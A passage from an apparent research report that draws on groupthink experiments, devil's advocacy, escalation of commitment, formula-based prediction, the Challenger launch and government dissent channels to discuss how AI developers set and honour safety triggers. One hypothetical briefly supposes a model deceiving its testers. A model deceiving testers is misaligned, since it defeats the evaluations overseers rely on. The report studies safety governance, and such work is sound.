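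Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed eleven laboratory studies, including Flowers', and found weak or no support for the idea that cohesion causes groupthink. Some cohesive groups were more confident or discouraged dissent, but in several experiments members of cohesive groups censored themselves less. He also reported a 1994 meta-analysis of nine studies, which found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. It did find hints of harm in larger groups whose members were close because they liked one another rather than because they were committed to the task.

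The findings on leadership were more consistent. Four studies supported Janis, and a fifth gave mixed results. In three of these studies, the experimenters gave each member some information that nobody else had, to see whether it came out in discussion. In Flowers' experiment, members shared less of it under directive leaders, and in another, they shared less when the leader had a strong need for power. In Leana's, groups of strangers shared less than groups that had worked together, and groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions. *Testing the groupthink model*, a later experiment, also found that groups discussed fewer facts and decided faster when the leader promoted a preferred solution.

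This pattern applies to AI surprises. One tester may have seen a model behave strangely, another may know that the test environment was faulty, and a security engineer may know that the model's weights are poorly protected. A chief executive who opens the meeting by saying that the model looks safe to release, or that it must be shut down, may never hear all three facts.

*Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, by Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, provides the clearest laboratory evidence of bad decisions. In the first experiment, 60 groups of three students worked on the problem of an assembly line held up by a slow, ageing worker. To raise cohesion, the experimenters gave some groups a name and had them list what they had in common, while the others listed their differences. To create threat, they filmed some groups and told them that recordings of badly functioning groups would be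 shown in training classes. Two coders rated the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring extra workers when none were available scored 1, and having the workers rotate hourly scored 7.

| Average quality of solution | Low cohesion | High cohesion |
|---|---|---|
| Low threat | 2.32 | 3.40 |
| High threat | 3.87 | 2.39 |

Groups that were both threatened and cohesive produced poor solutions, as Janis would have expected. But groups that were neither did just as badly. Threatened groups with low cohesion (no shared identity) did best, though their average score was still slightly below 4, the score for an adequate but incomplete solution. Pressure seems to have helped these groups, so the results are no simple evidence that it harms judgment.

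It is also unclear what the experimenters changed. Students in the groups meant to be cohesive did not rate their groups as more cohesive in this experiment, although a second experiment confirmed that the technique worked. The groupthink symptoms that students reported were also not highest in the groups with both threat and cohesion.

In a third experiment, Turner and colleagues found that threatened, cohesive groups made better decisions when given an excuse for doing badly than when given none. The researchers concluded that groupthink is partly a joint effort to protect the group's image. On this view, leaders might dismiss evidence that their model is dangerous because accepting it would reflect badly on them. A trigger could weaken that motive by letting them stop work without admitting a mistake, but no group in these experiments had such a rule.

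An institution would also have trouble finding out whether it had groupthink. Janis's symptoms are mostly private thoughts, and a group that silences dissent may sincerely report that it welcomes dissent. Esser described a commercial questionnaire with five items for each symptom. In a sample of 284 people, the reliability of the symptom scales ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, where values near 0 mean that a scale's items barely relate to one another. Regulators therefore couldn't safely use such a staff survey to decide whether to trust a company's discretion. They would learn more by checking whether the leader spoke first and what information reached the meeting.

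### Ways to improve a group's judgment

If the main problems are a directive leader and a narrow discussion, an institution might be able to fix them without giving up discretion. Experimenters have tested several ways to do this.

The simplest way to improve a group's decisions is to hold its members answerable for them. In an experiment that Esser reviewed, Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld had students act as prison administrators and make three decisions after a riot. Groups whose members expected to answer for their choices, individually or together, found it harder to agree than other groups did, but they shared influence more evenly, took fewer risks and made better decisions. In a follow-up with a different task, the effects appeared mainly in groups of men.

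The voting rule may matter too. Kameda and Sugimori found that groups made worse decisions when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. Requiring unanimity can put pressure on the last dissenter to give in, so it may not make an AI company's safety committee as careful as its members might expect.

A group can build criticism into its procedure. In devil's advocacy, the group assigns someone to attack a proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, someone prepares a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. Researchers usually compare both methods with an "expert" approach, in which decision-makers receive a recommendation without organized criticism. Many company safety reviews probably resemble the expert approach, because the testing team sends a report to executives, who act on it.

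In a meta-analysis of the experiments up to 1990, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the expert approach, while the evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. In a later paper, *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, Valacich and Schwenk described past research as favoring both techniques over the expert approach.

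Fjermestad's *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (2019) surveyed 52 studies published since 1969. The experiments, mostly with students, favored devil's advocacy, while case and field studies with practicing managers supported dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad noted that the field studies clearly involved leadership, which the experiments left out. Managers in the field studies also chose to take part in a demanding exercise, and without random assignment it is difficult to separate the effect of the technique from the effect of the kind of organization that adopts it.

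In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to produce a plan. An institution could use either technique when it has several weeks to decide whether to release a model. Neither would fit easily into the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows staff to show that a security alarm is false, so rules for such alarms need to specify a default action.

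An assigned critic may also be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case. They believed the arguments they saw came from other participants, but the experimenters had written them all. In the conditions with dissent, a third person made the same arguments for a high award. The experimenters told some participants that this was the person's own opinion, and told others that the person had been asked to play devil's advocate.

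*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier study, where participants listed their thoughts about a case, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups produced in their own experiment. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In one condition the group knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, in another it knew that the advocate did not, and in the third it didn't know the advocate's view.

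The first of these conditions implies that if a safety researcher already believes a model is dangerous, a company may make the objection less effective by appointing that person as official critic, because colleagues can treat it as part of the job. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't properly argue with someone who is pretending.

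These findings are consistent with Schwenk's, because he compared assigned criticism with none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with genuine dissent. A devil's advocate is probably better than nothing when nobody in the room disagrees, but an institution will gain more by making sure that anyone who does disagree can speak. However, strangers in a laboratory face none of the risks that an employee takes by speaking up.

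### Students and short tasks

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. If groups randomly assigned a directive leader share less information, the leader's behavior is very likely the cause. Historical cases can't establish this, because historians already know the outcome and may look harder for faults in decisions that went wrong.

Esser describes an analysis by Philip Tetlock and colleagues of ten historical decisions, most of them in American foreign policy. They found that the search for agreement was strongly linked to organizational faults, such as insulation and a leader who promotes one solution, but only weakly linked to cohesion. Both findings match the laboratory experiments, which makes it more likely that leadership and procedure also matter in groups with real power.

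The comparison still has limits. According to a National Academies review, the typical group in social psychology resembles a jury, whose members have similar information, no ranks and an instruction to reach consensus. Work teams usually have ranks and specialized roles. In Leana's study of groupthink, groups had 20 minutes to choose which employees to lay off. In the high-stakes condition of Turner and colleagues' experiment, participants faced the prospect of an embarrassing video. A company facing a dangerous model may have specialist staff, weeks to decide and billions of dollars at risk.

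These differences could make the effects larger or smaller. Experts are better equipped to correct a bad leader, but they also have careers to protect. A few experiments have come closer to real institutions. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers who were rising quickly in their organization, and found that dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than seeking consensus. But a manager working on an exercise still has nothing to lose from the answer. *Groupthink in decision making* (1980), a thesis that also found leadership more important than cohesion, recommended testing the theory in settings closer to the high-level groups that Janis had described.

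The student experiments measured the facts groups mentioned, the solutions they proposed and the quality of their plans. Their main gap is that they did not usually show groups a series of true and false warnings and count each kind of error. The results therefore can't be used to determine whether a government's officials are more likely to dismiss a dangerous model or to overreact to a harmless one. Nor can they be used to estimate the probability of pressure, on which the result of the worked example depended. The experiments are useful in practice because they identify conditions that an institution can change, above all how its leader runs meetings.

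### If-then plans

In psychological research, the plans that most resemble triggers are "implementation intentions", which take the form "if situation X arises, I will do Y". Someone who wants to exercise more might plan, "If it is 6 p.m. on Monday, I will go for a run." According to the theory, the plan works because the person notices the situation more readily and then begins the action with little further thought.

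*Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* (Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2006) combined 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants in total. Most compared people who had a goal and an if-then plan with people who had only the goal. The plans improved goal attainment by 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, the average person with a plan did better than about 74 percent of people without one.

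*The When and How of Planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), a much larger review that combined 642 tests, found similar but more varied effects. The averages ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on whether the tests measured thoughts, feelings or behavior. At the lower end, the average planner would do better than only about 61 percent of non-planners. Plans worked better when they had an explicit if-then form, when people had rehearsed them, and when people were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

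Simple plans can also fail outside the laboratory. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions*, Carrera and colleagues (2018) had members of a private gym plan when they would work out, but the plans did not increase their visits.

AI developers can take only limited lessons from this research, because if-then plans mostly help people who still want to act but might forget, hesitate or miss the moment. A rehearsed plan would probably help a security engineer who has to disconnect a model during an attack, for example. But the argument for triggers based on time inconsistency concerns leaders who notice the signal and no longer want to do what they promised. A private plan does little in that situation unless the leaders are penalized for breaking it or someone else can carry it out.

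*Implementation Intentions and Disengagement from a Failing Goal Pursuit* (Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen, 2007) also offers evidence on what the "then" part of an if-then plan should require. Participants worked with a strategy that was going badly. Some had planned to respond to disappointing feedback by switching strategies, and others by thinking about how things had been going. When there were signs of recent improvement, participants who had planned to reflect took them into account, while those who had planned to switch tended to switch anyway.

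This is a small version of the choice between a trigger that requires action and one that requires a review. The automatic plan protects people against finding excuses to carry on, but it also leads them to ignore good news. Where missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, ignoring some reassuring evidence may be acceptable. The experiment can't show how the same choice would work in a company whose staff want the review to come out a particular way.

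### Stopping a failing project

Leaders who have invested heavily in an AI model may be reluctant to accept that it is dangerous. The closest laboratory evidence is on escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a failing choice because of what one has already put into it.

Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, established the basic method. In it, 240 business students played a company executive dividing research money between two divisions. Some students made the first funding choice themselves, while others were told that an earlier executive had made it. They then learned how the chosen division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students who had chosen a division that did badly gave it about $13 million on average, compared with averages of about $8 million to $9.5 million in the other three conditions. Personal responsibility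 for a failure therefore led people to invest more in it.

*Deescalation Strategies* (Simonson and Staw, 1992) compared ways to keep people from persisting with a failing course of action. Students funded a product, learned that it had done poorly and decided how to spend further money. In one condition, they had set minimum results in advance, on the understanding that the policy would change if the product fell short. This was among the most effective techniques. Making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker also worked well, as did judging people by how they had made the decision instead of how it turned out.

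The minimum target is a small-scale trigger, with a signal, a threshold and an action that the decision-makers set before they had a failure to defend. The experiment supports the claim that a threshold can restrain people who would otherwise excuse bad news about their own project. The other two techniques leave the decision entirely to judgment, so the study also supports a better kind of discretion. A board could get some of the same benefit by promising not to punish executives for reporting that an expensive model is unsafe.

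If-then plans can also help groups judge a failing project. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer (2015) had groups decide how much more to invest after bad news. Some groups had planned to take a neutral observer's view of the project whenever they made an investment decision, and they escalated their commitment less than groups without the plan. This plan, too, specified how to judge but left the decision open.

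These tasks make failure unusually easy to recognize, because sales are plainly low and participants know what would count as missing the target. When a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities, the results are often ambiguous enough that its leaders can argue about whether the threshold has been reached. A minimum target can keep someone from excusing a clear result, but it helps less when the result is in dispute. It also doesn't protect against the opposite error of stopping too early, since an experiment built around a failing project rewards stopping.

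### Formulas and experts

A trigger also replaces judgment at an earlier stage, when someone has to interpret the evidence. Psychologists call it mechanical prediction when a fixed formula or table combines the evidence, and clinical prediction when an expert does so by judgment. A parole board, for example, can add up points for age and previous convictions, or discuss each prisoner and form an overall impression.

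*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined 136 studies of predictions about health and behavior. Mechanical predictions, which are made by formula, were about 10 percent more accurate on average than experts' predictions. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts in only 6 to 16 percent. In the rest, the two were about equal. The experts' experience made little difference, and they did comparatively worse when they had interviewed the person. Formulas have the advantage of giving the same evidence the same weight every time.

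The gap between formulas and expert judgment can be larger in hiring. Kuncel and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, compared the two methods when both used the same information about applicants. Formulas' predictions of job performance correlated at 0.44 with actual performance, compared with 0.28 for experts' predictions, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

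For AI companies, this suggests separating two jobs that safety committees often combine. Experts can decide which tests matter and score the parts that require judgment, such as how much a model's answer would help an attacker. A rule fixed beforehand can then combine the scores. OpenAI instead uses "holistic judgment" to combine all the evidence, a task that formulas tend to do better than experts.

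Researchers could fit the formulas in these studies to hundreds of past cases with known outcomes, such as which prisoners offended again, but no AI developer has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate how much weight a trigger should give a hacking score. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that formulas often beat expert judgment even when they gave every factor equal weight, so this lack of data matters less than it seems. But someone still had to know which factors to include and whether each raised or lowered the prediction, and experts may not agree even on that for a new kind of AI ability.

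An expert should sometimes override even a good formula. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. Suppose a formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, because they are too rare to appear in the data, but anyone can see that he will stay at home.

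An AI trigger could have "broken legs", facts that justify overriding it, in both directions. A high score on a hacking test means little if staff discover that the answers were in the model's training data, and a low score means little if a software fault cut the model off from its tools during the test. Unlike a sense that the result doesn't fit the model, each of these facts is specific, can be checked, and plainly changes what the score means.

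People too often believe a case is an exception that justifies overriding a rule. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. They estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Some people can therefore use discretion well, but unless an institution can identify them, giving everyone the same power to override will mostly make its decisions worse.

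Experiments on people working with AI systems show the same problem in a wider range of tasks. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Adding a human check to a trigger therefore does not guarantee a better decision. It helps if the reviewers are good at spotting the trigger's mistakes. Most of these experiments let people learn from repeated cases, but reviewers of a rare AI danger may get almost no practice.

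How sure a reviewer should be also depends on how harmful each error would be. In the earlier example, action is warranted once the probability of danger exceeds 10 percent. A reviewer should therefore be more than 90 percent sure that the model is harmless before canceling an action that a trigger requires, but needs only a probability of danger above 10 percent to act when the trigger has not fired. An escape clause could require a specific, checkable fact before anyone cancels an action, while letting staff order a temporary pause on weaker evidence.

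## Field studies of organizations under threat and of dissent channels

Managers in real organizations risk their jobs and bring years of habit to a decision, whereas the participants in these experiments risked little more than an embarrassing video. Field studies of managers are weaker evidence about causes, because researchers can't randomly assign managers to a crisis, but the situations they examine are closer to that of an AI developer with an alarming test result.

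### How companies respond to threats

In his 2005 study of newspapers facing the internet, Clark Gilbert distinguished resource rigidity, a failure to move money and staff to a new problem, from routine rigidity, a failure to change how the organization uses them. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a research digest from the business school ESCP, he argued that managers had to see the change as a threat before they would move resources, but that seeing it that way made their routines more rigid. Newspapers whose managers felt threatened put money into their websites, but they also concentrated authority, experimented less and tended to copy the printed paper onto the screen.

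An organization in this state can overreact and dismiss the danger at the same time. Suppose an AI developer learns that a model has deceived its testers, triples its safety budget, and then puts the next model through the same tests. The larger budget would look like an overreaction, even though keeping the same tests dismisses the danger. A trigger that requires only more effort could produce this result, so the trigger has to specify what people will do differently.

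Gilbert's remedy was a separate unit, whose managers could treat the new technology as an opportunity because they didn't have to fight for resources. Lorenz Graf-Vlachy and colleagues later repeated his study with German booksellers and European mobile phone companies, and only partly agreed with him. According to ESCP, they found that the fear of loss freed up resources only when managers felt they had moderate control. The prospect of a gain could also free up resources, as long as managers felt in control. This fits the laboratory evidence that people handle a threat better when they feel able to cope.

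Some threatened companies become more inventive. Furr and Snow (2012), in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, followed the entire carburetor industry over twenty years as a new technology threatened to replace its product. The companies moved resources around, recombined ideas and produced a burst of improvement that Furr and Snow called a "last gasp". Such a burst can save an old technology or give its makers false hope, so energetic action is poor evidence that a company has understood its problem.

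A company's wealth may also affect its response. Audia and Greve started from two conflicting theories, one predicting that companies take more risks when their results disappoint, and the other that they take fewer. They argued that it depends on whether managers see a gap they can repair or a threat to the company's survival, and that managers with large resources can see a gap and so take more risks. In *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*, Asija and Ringov used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events take the place of random assignment. They found that the threat of losing knowledge could make a company's research more rigid, though some companies stayed adaptive.

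According to the 2025 review of the threat-rigidity literature, researchers had drifted from the theory's core claims. These studies show how easily that happens, since each measures something different, whether spending, routines, inventions or risk-taking. A company can become more rigid in one of these respects and more flexible in another, so counting the studies for and against "rigidity" would not show how often threatened organizations become rigid.

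These studies are also hard to apply to AI because nearly all of them examined threats to the company's own business. A rival's new model is that kind of threat, but a developer's own dangerous model mainly threatens other people. The research may therefore be a better guide to how a developer will respond to its competitors than to how it will respond to its own safety tests. If Audia and Greve are right, a rich developer that falls behind will take more risks, which could include releasing a model its testers are worried about.

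### Groupthink in the historical record

Janis built his theory of groupthink from historical cases. In 1979, Philip Tetlock tested it by analyzing the public statements of leaders involved in decisions that Janis had already classified. Leaders in the groupthink cases, such as the Bay of Pigs, described the issues more simply and spoke more favorably of the United States and its allies than leaders in the successful cases. Janis's theory also predicted that they would stereotype their opponents more, but they did not. Public statements are limited evidence, however, because a leader may simplify for an audience and reason carefully in private.

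In *Assessing political group dynamics*, Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992) studied how political groups work internally. They used a Q-sort, in which a reader ranks a fixed set of statements by how well each describes a case. Because every group is described in the same terms, researchers can compare cabinets from different decades. As the previous section noted, the search for agreement was associated with organizational faults far more strongly than with cohesion.

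Two of the cases also weaken the evidence that careful discussion leads to good results. In 1975, President Ford sent marines to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized. About as many American servicemen died as there were crew members to rescue. In 1980, President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran failed in the desert, and eight servicemen died. In both cases, Tetlock and colleagues found many more signs of vigilance than of groupthink. A group can weigh its options properly and still fail because of poor information, bad luck or a lack of good options.

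This matters for anyone judging discretion by its record. If an AI developer releases a model after careful discussion, the presence or absence of harm doesn't show whether the discussion was sound.

Other researchers have doubted that groupthink theory is needed at all. Esser cites a 1990 review in which most empirical studies gave groupthink only partial support, and describes Glen Whyte's proposal to explain the same fiascos with prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains and losses. People who think every option is a loss tend to gamble on avoiding the loss altogether. On that account, a group could choose recklessly without suppressing any dissent. One well-documented launch decision shows signs of both this kind of gamble and suppressed dissent.

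### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket boosters that two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended that NASA wait for warmer weather. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident took testimony from almost everyone involved, so readers can follow the decision nearly hour by hour.

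The engineers had reason to worry about cold. On the coldest earlier launch, a year before, the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C). Gas got past the primary rings in two joints of the type that later failed on Challenger, and it left black soot. In bench tests after that launch, an O-ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

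On the afternoon of 27 January, the forecast for the planned launch time was 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers met, and at 5:45 p.m. the company raised its concerns in a call with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. Marshall's deputy shuttle manager, Judson Lovingood, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay and thought Arnold Aldrich, the program manager above him and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, should know. But Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

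A longer call began at 8:45 p.m. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, presented the recommendation not to launch below 53°F. His engineers had never flown in colder conditions and didn't know how much lower they could go, but they had not calculated that the seal would fail at 52°F. When NASA asked Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that much more had leaked on the cold flight, but he had no further data.

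NASA's managers reacted badly to Thiokol's advice against launching. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that the launch rules set no temperature limit for the joint and that Thiokol was proposing to write one on the eve of a launch. With such a limit, he said, they might not be able to fly until April.

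Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, Thompson with a sketch and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the final decision. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the evidence was inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. Reinartz asked if anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

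Some of this looks like groupthink. The deciding group was small and under pressure, and the silence at the end gave a false impression of agreement. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, heard at five the next morning only that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. But rather than censor themselves, the engineers had spent hours raising objections with people who could stop the launch.

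The burden of proof shifted during the evening. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That night, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, observed that Boisjoly could never have proved this, because most of the joints did not fail.

By the reasoning in the theory section, the engineers didn't need to prove that the launch was unsafe. If losing a shuttle and its crew is 99 times as bad as a delay, a 1 percent chance of disaster is enough to justify waiting. With his remark about April, Mulloy was arguing that a false alarm would do far more harm than a day or two's delay, because a permanent limit of 53°F could have grounded the shuttle for much of the winter. But nobody had to settle the permanent limit that night; they could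 have waited for a warmer day and argued about it afterwards.

### Would a launch rule have held?

If NASA had adopted a 53°F limit the previous summer, Mulloy could not have complained that Thiokol was inventing it on the eve of a launch. Three written rules already applied to Challenger, and people got around each of them, so it is harder to say whether NASA would have obeyed the limit.

The closest thing to a pre-committed trigger was a rule about the O-rings themselves. In June 1985, engineers found that a primary ring in the nozzle joint of an earlier flight had never sealed, and that heat had eroded the backup ring. Mulloy and a Marshall committee responded with a "launch constraint". A problem under constraint was supposed to block every launch until someone had resolved it or could give sufficient reason to conclude that it would not recur. But the Presidential Commission found that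 Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights and then for Challenger. He told the commission he thought a constraint meant they had to "address" the problem at each readiness review. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to the program manager's level, but the senior officials who approved the launch didn't know this one existed.

The constraint also covered the wrong joint. Marshall imposed it because of damage to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's booster failed at a field joint, one of those connecting the rocket's segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why he hadn't constrained both, since the analysis that had proved wrong for one joint was suspect for the other. He said that damage to a backup ring had been the new and significant event, and that by then they had seen it only in the nozzle joint.

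The booster's specification also had a precise temperature limit, but this did not prevent an argument over which temperature it applied to. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued during the private conference that the motor was qualified only between 40 and 90°F. According to his testimony, Mulloy replied that the 40 degrees referred to the propellant's average temperature, which was 55°F. McDonald thought this absurd, because so much propellant insulates itself and would hardly cool in hours of extreme cold.

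The remaining rule concerned the weather at sea, where ships were waiting to recover the spent boosters. The storm exceeded the stated limits, so Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at 11:30 p.m. Aldrich considered it and decided to go ahead, as the rule allowed. Mulloy didn't mention the two hours of argument about the O-rings during the call. He told the Presidential Commission that no launch criterion had been violated, so the matter belonged at his own level, where he had resolved it.

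That telephone call is the best evidence that a rule would have helped. Aldrich, the program manager, heard about the likely loss of some parachutes because a written limit required it. He heard nothing about a possible loss of the crew, because no limit required anyone to report that risk to him. A temperature criterion for the joint would have brought the question to him, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Lucas also testified that he would have objected if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch, though he said this after seven people had died, when it would have been hard to say otherwise.

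If Mulloy could have waived a limit alone, he would probably have waived it, as he did the launch constraint. A limit that only Aldrich or his superiors could waive would have had a fair chance of stopping the launch, mainly because someone would have had to tell them. This suggests that the team responsible for shipping an AI model should not be able to waive a trigger, and that the developer's top leaders should automatically be told of every waiver. OpenAI's framework partly meets this standard because the chief executive makes the final decision and the board can reverse it, but it still depends on what the people below them choose to report.

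### The State Department's Dissent Channel

Thiokol's engineers had no route around their managers. A dissent channel provides one. If someone must reply by a set date, the channel also works as a small trigger for review, with a formal objection as the signal and a considered answer as the required action.

The US State Department has the oldest well-known dissent channel. Its first procedures let staff submit dissents but required nobody to act on them. The head of the Open Forum, a staff body, objected and asked for an office with a duty to respond (The Foreign Service Journal, 2023). In April 1972, the department created the Dissent Channel and put its Policy Planning Staff, the secretary of state's in-house strategists, in charge. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), that office must acknowledge a message within two working days and give a substantive reply within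 30 to 60. It normally passes the message to the secretary, the deputy secretary and the top official for political affairs.

The U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1998) provided for discipline of anyone who retaliated against a dissenter or revealed a dissent message to unauthorized people. It restricted the dissent channel to substantive foreign policy, so staff could not use it to complain about management.

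The channel's early record was discouraging. According to an article published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which funds journalists, it received four messages in 1972. In the first, Jack Perry objected to the bombing of North Vietnam that Christmas, but his message changed nothing. In 1974, Thomas Boyatt, who ran the Cyprus desk, used the channel to oppose Henry Kissinger's policy there. He lost the post within days. Five months later, the department replied only to acknowledge that it had received his message.

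Later dissenters acted in larger groups but had little more success. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, and President Obama did not order them. In 2017, about a thousand staff signed a message against President Trump's ban on travelers from seven mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary said that they could "get with the program" or go. The administration later rewrote the order because courts had blocked it, not because of the message.

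The Kabul message of July 2021 is the hardest test of the channel, because events moved faster than its deadline. Stars and Stripes (2023) reported that diplomats at the embassy in Afghanistan wrote on 13 July to express urgent concern about deteriorating security. The 23 signatories warned that the government was not properly prepared for the withdrawal, according to press reports cited in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Subpoenas Dissent Channel Cable, Response from State Department*. Kabul fell on 15 August, nine days before the deadline of thirty working days would have expired on 24 August.

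The department did reply. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told Congress that September that he had read the message. He said that it did not contain a prediction of a collapse before American forces left, and that some of the steps it urged were already under way. Outsiders had trouble checking this. McCaul (2023), the committee's chairman, complained in a May 2023 letter to Blinken that the committee had received only a briefing and summaries of the message and the reply. So the channel got a warning to the secretary in time to matter, but there is no good public evidence that the warning changed the evacuation.

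The Congressional Research Service pointed out that confidentiality makes the channel's overall effect hard to judge. Confidentiality probably also makes the record look worse than it is, because diplomats may have a strong reason to leak a dissent that failed but no reason to leak one that succeeded. An article in the Foreign Service Journal defends the secrecy on the grounds that people write more candidly when they expect a message to stay inside the department, and that leaks turn the channel into a political weapon. Holly Holzer, who co-wrote the article, had overseen the channel.

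A wider review, *Stifling Dissent* (2020) by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), an independent watchdog, examined dissent channels at six federal agencies and was less favorable. Many employees called the channels a waste of time and feared retaliation, although some who had used them said they suffered none. POGO found few public cases in which a dissent changed a policy or led to serious reconsideration. It also distinguished channels that only report a disagreement from those that also resolve it.

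### Procedures that resolve a disagreement, and offices paid to disagree

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, does more than reply to employees who disagree with an agency position. An employee can file a "differing professional opinion", and a small panel of staff not involved in the dispute examines it. The employee can suggest names for one of the panel's seats. A senior manager reads the panel's report and issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal. The agency aims to decide within about four months and can publish the file if the employee agrees.

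One such dispute was about whether a plant had already exceeded a limit. Michael Peck, formerly the agency's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that newly studied faults nearby could shake the reactors harder than their license allowed for. He said the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it met the license. The agency concluded in 2014 that the plant already met its license, and the reactors kept running. A panel reviewed Peck's objection, and he received a reasoned answer and an appeal, but the decision did not change. The outcome doesn't show whether it should have changed.

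Another opinion had more effect but took far longer. In the early 1990s, Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, questioned the rules for keeping cracked steam generator tubes in service. An outside advisory committee did not review his case until around 2001. It saw no need for immediate action but thought several of his technical points had merit, and the agency added work on them to its research plans. A ten-year delay may be tolerable when metal cracks slowly, but an AI developer would have released several generations of models in that time.

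After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, Israel's military intelligence service set up a small office whose job is to argue against the prevailing assessment. This arrangement is closer to the experiments on devil's advocacy. The office can examine any subject and send its papers directly to senior commanders and political leaders. Public descriptions of the office don't mention a deadline for replying to its papers.

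In 2023, the prevailing assessment was that Hamas had been deterred from starting a war. According to Israeli press reports, the head of the office circulated papers questioning that view in the weeks before the attack of 7 October. The papers did not change the army's deployment on the Gaza border. A reader might discount such papers because an office whose job is to disagree will produce many false alarms. In laboratory studies, too, groups gained more from a sincere dissenter than from someone assigned to the role.

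Sincere dissent can also fail to prompt action. The *New York Times* reported that in July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched an invasion plan Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel praised her work but called the scenario imaginary. Her warning wasn't tied to any action. If the army had decided beforehand to send more troops to the border for a month whenever Hamas rehearsed the plan, the colonel would have had to explain why this exercise didn't count. Such a rule might also have sent troops to the border for many harmless exercises, and someone would have had to accept that in advance.

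### Staff of AI developers

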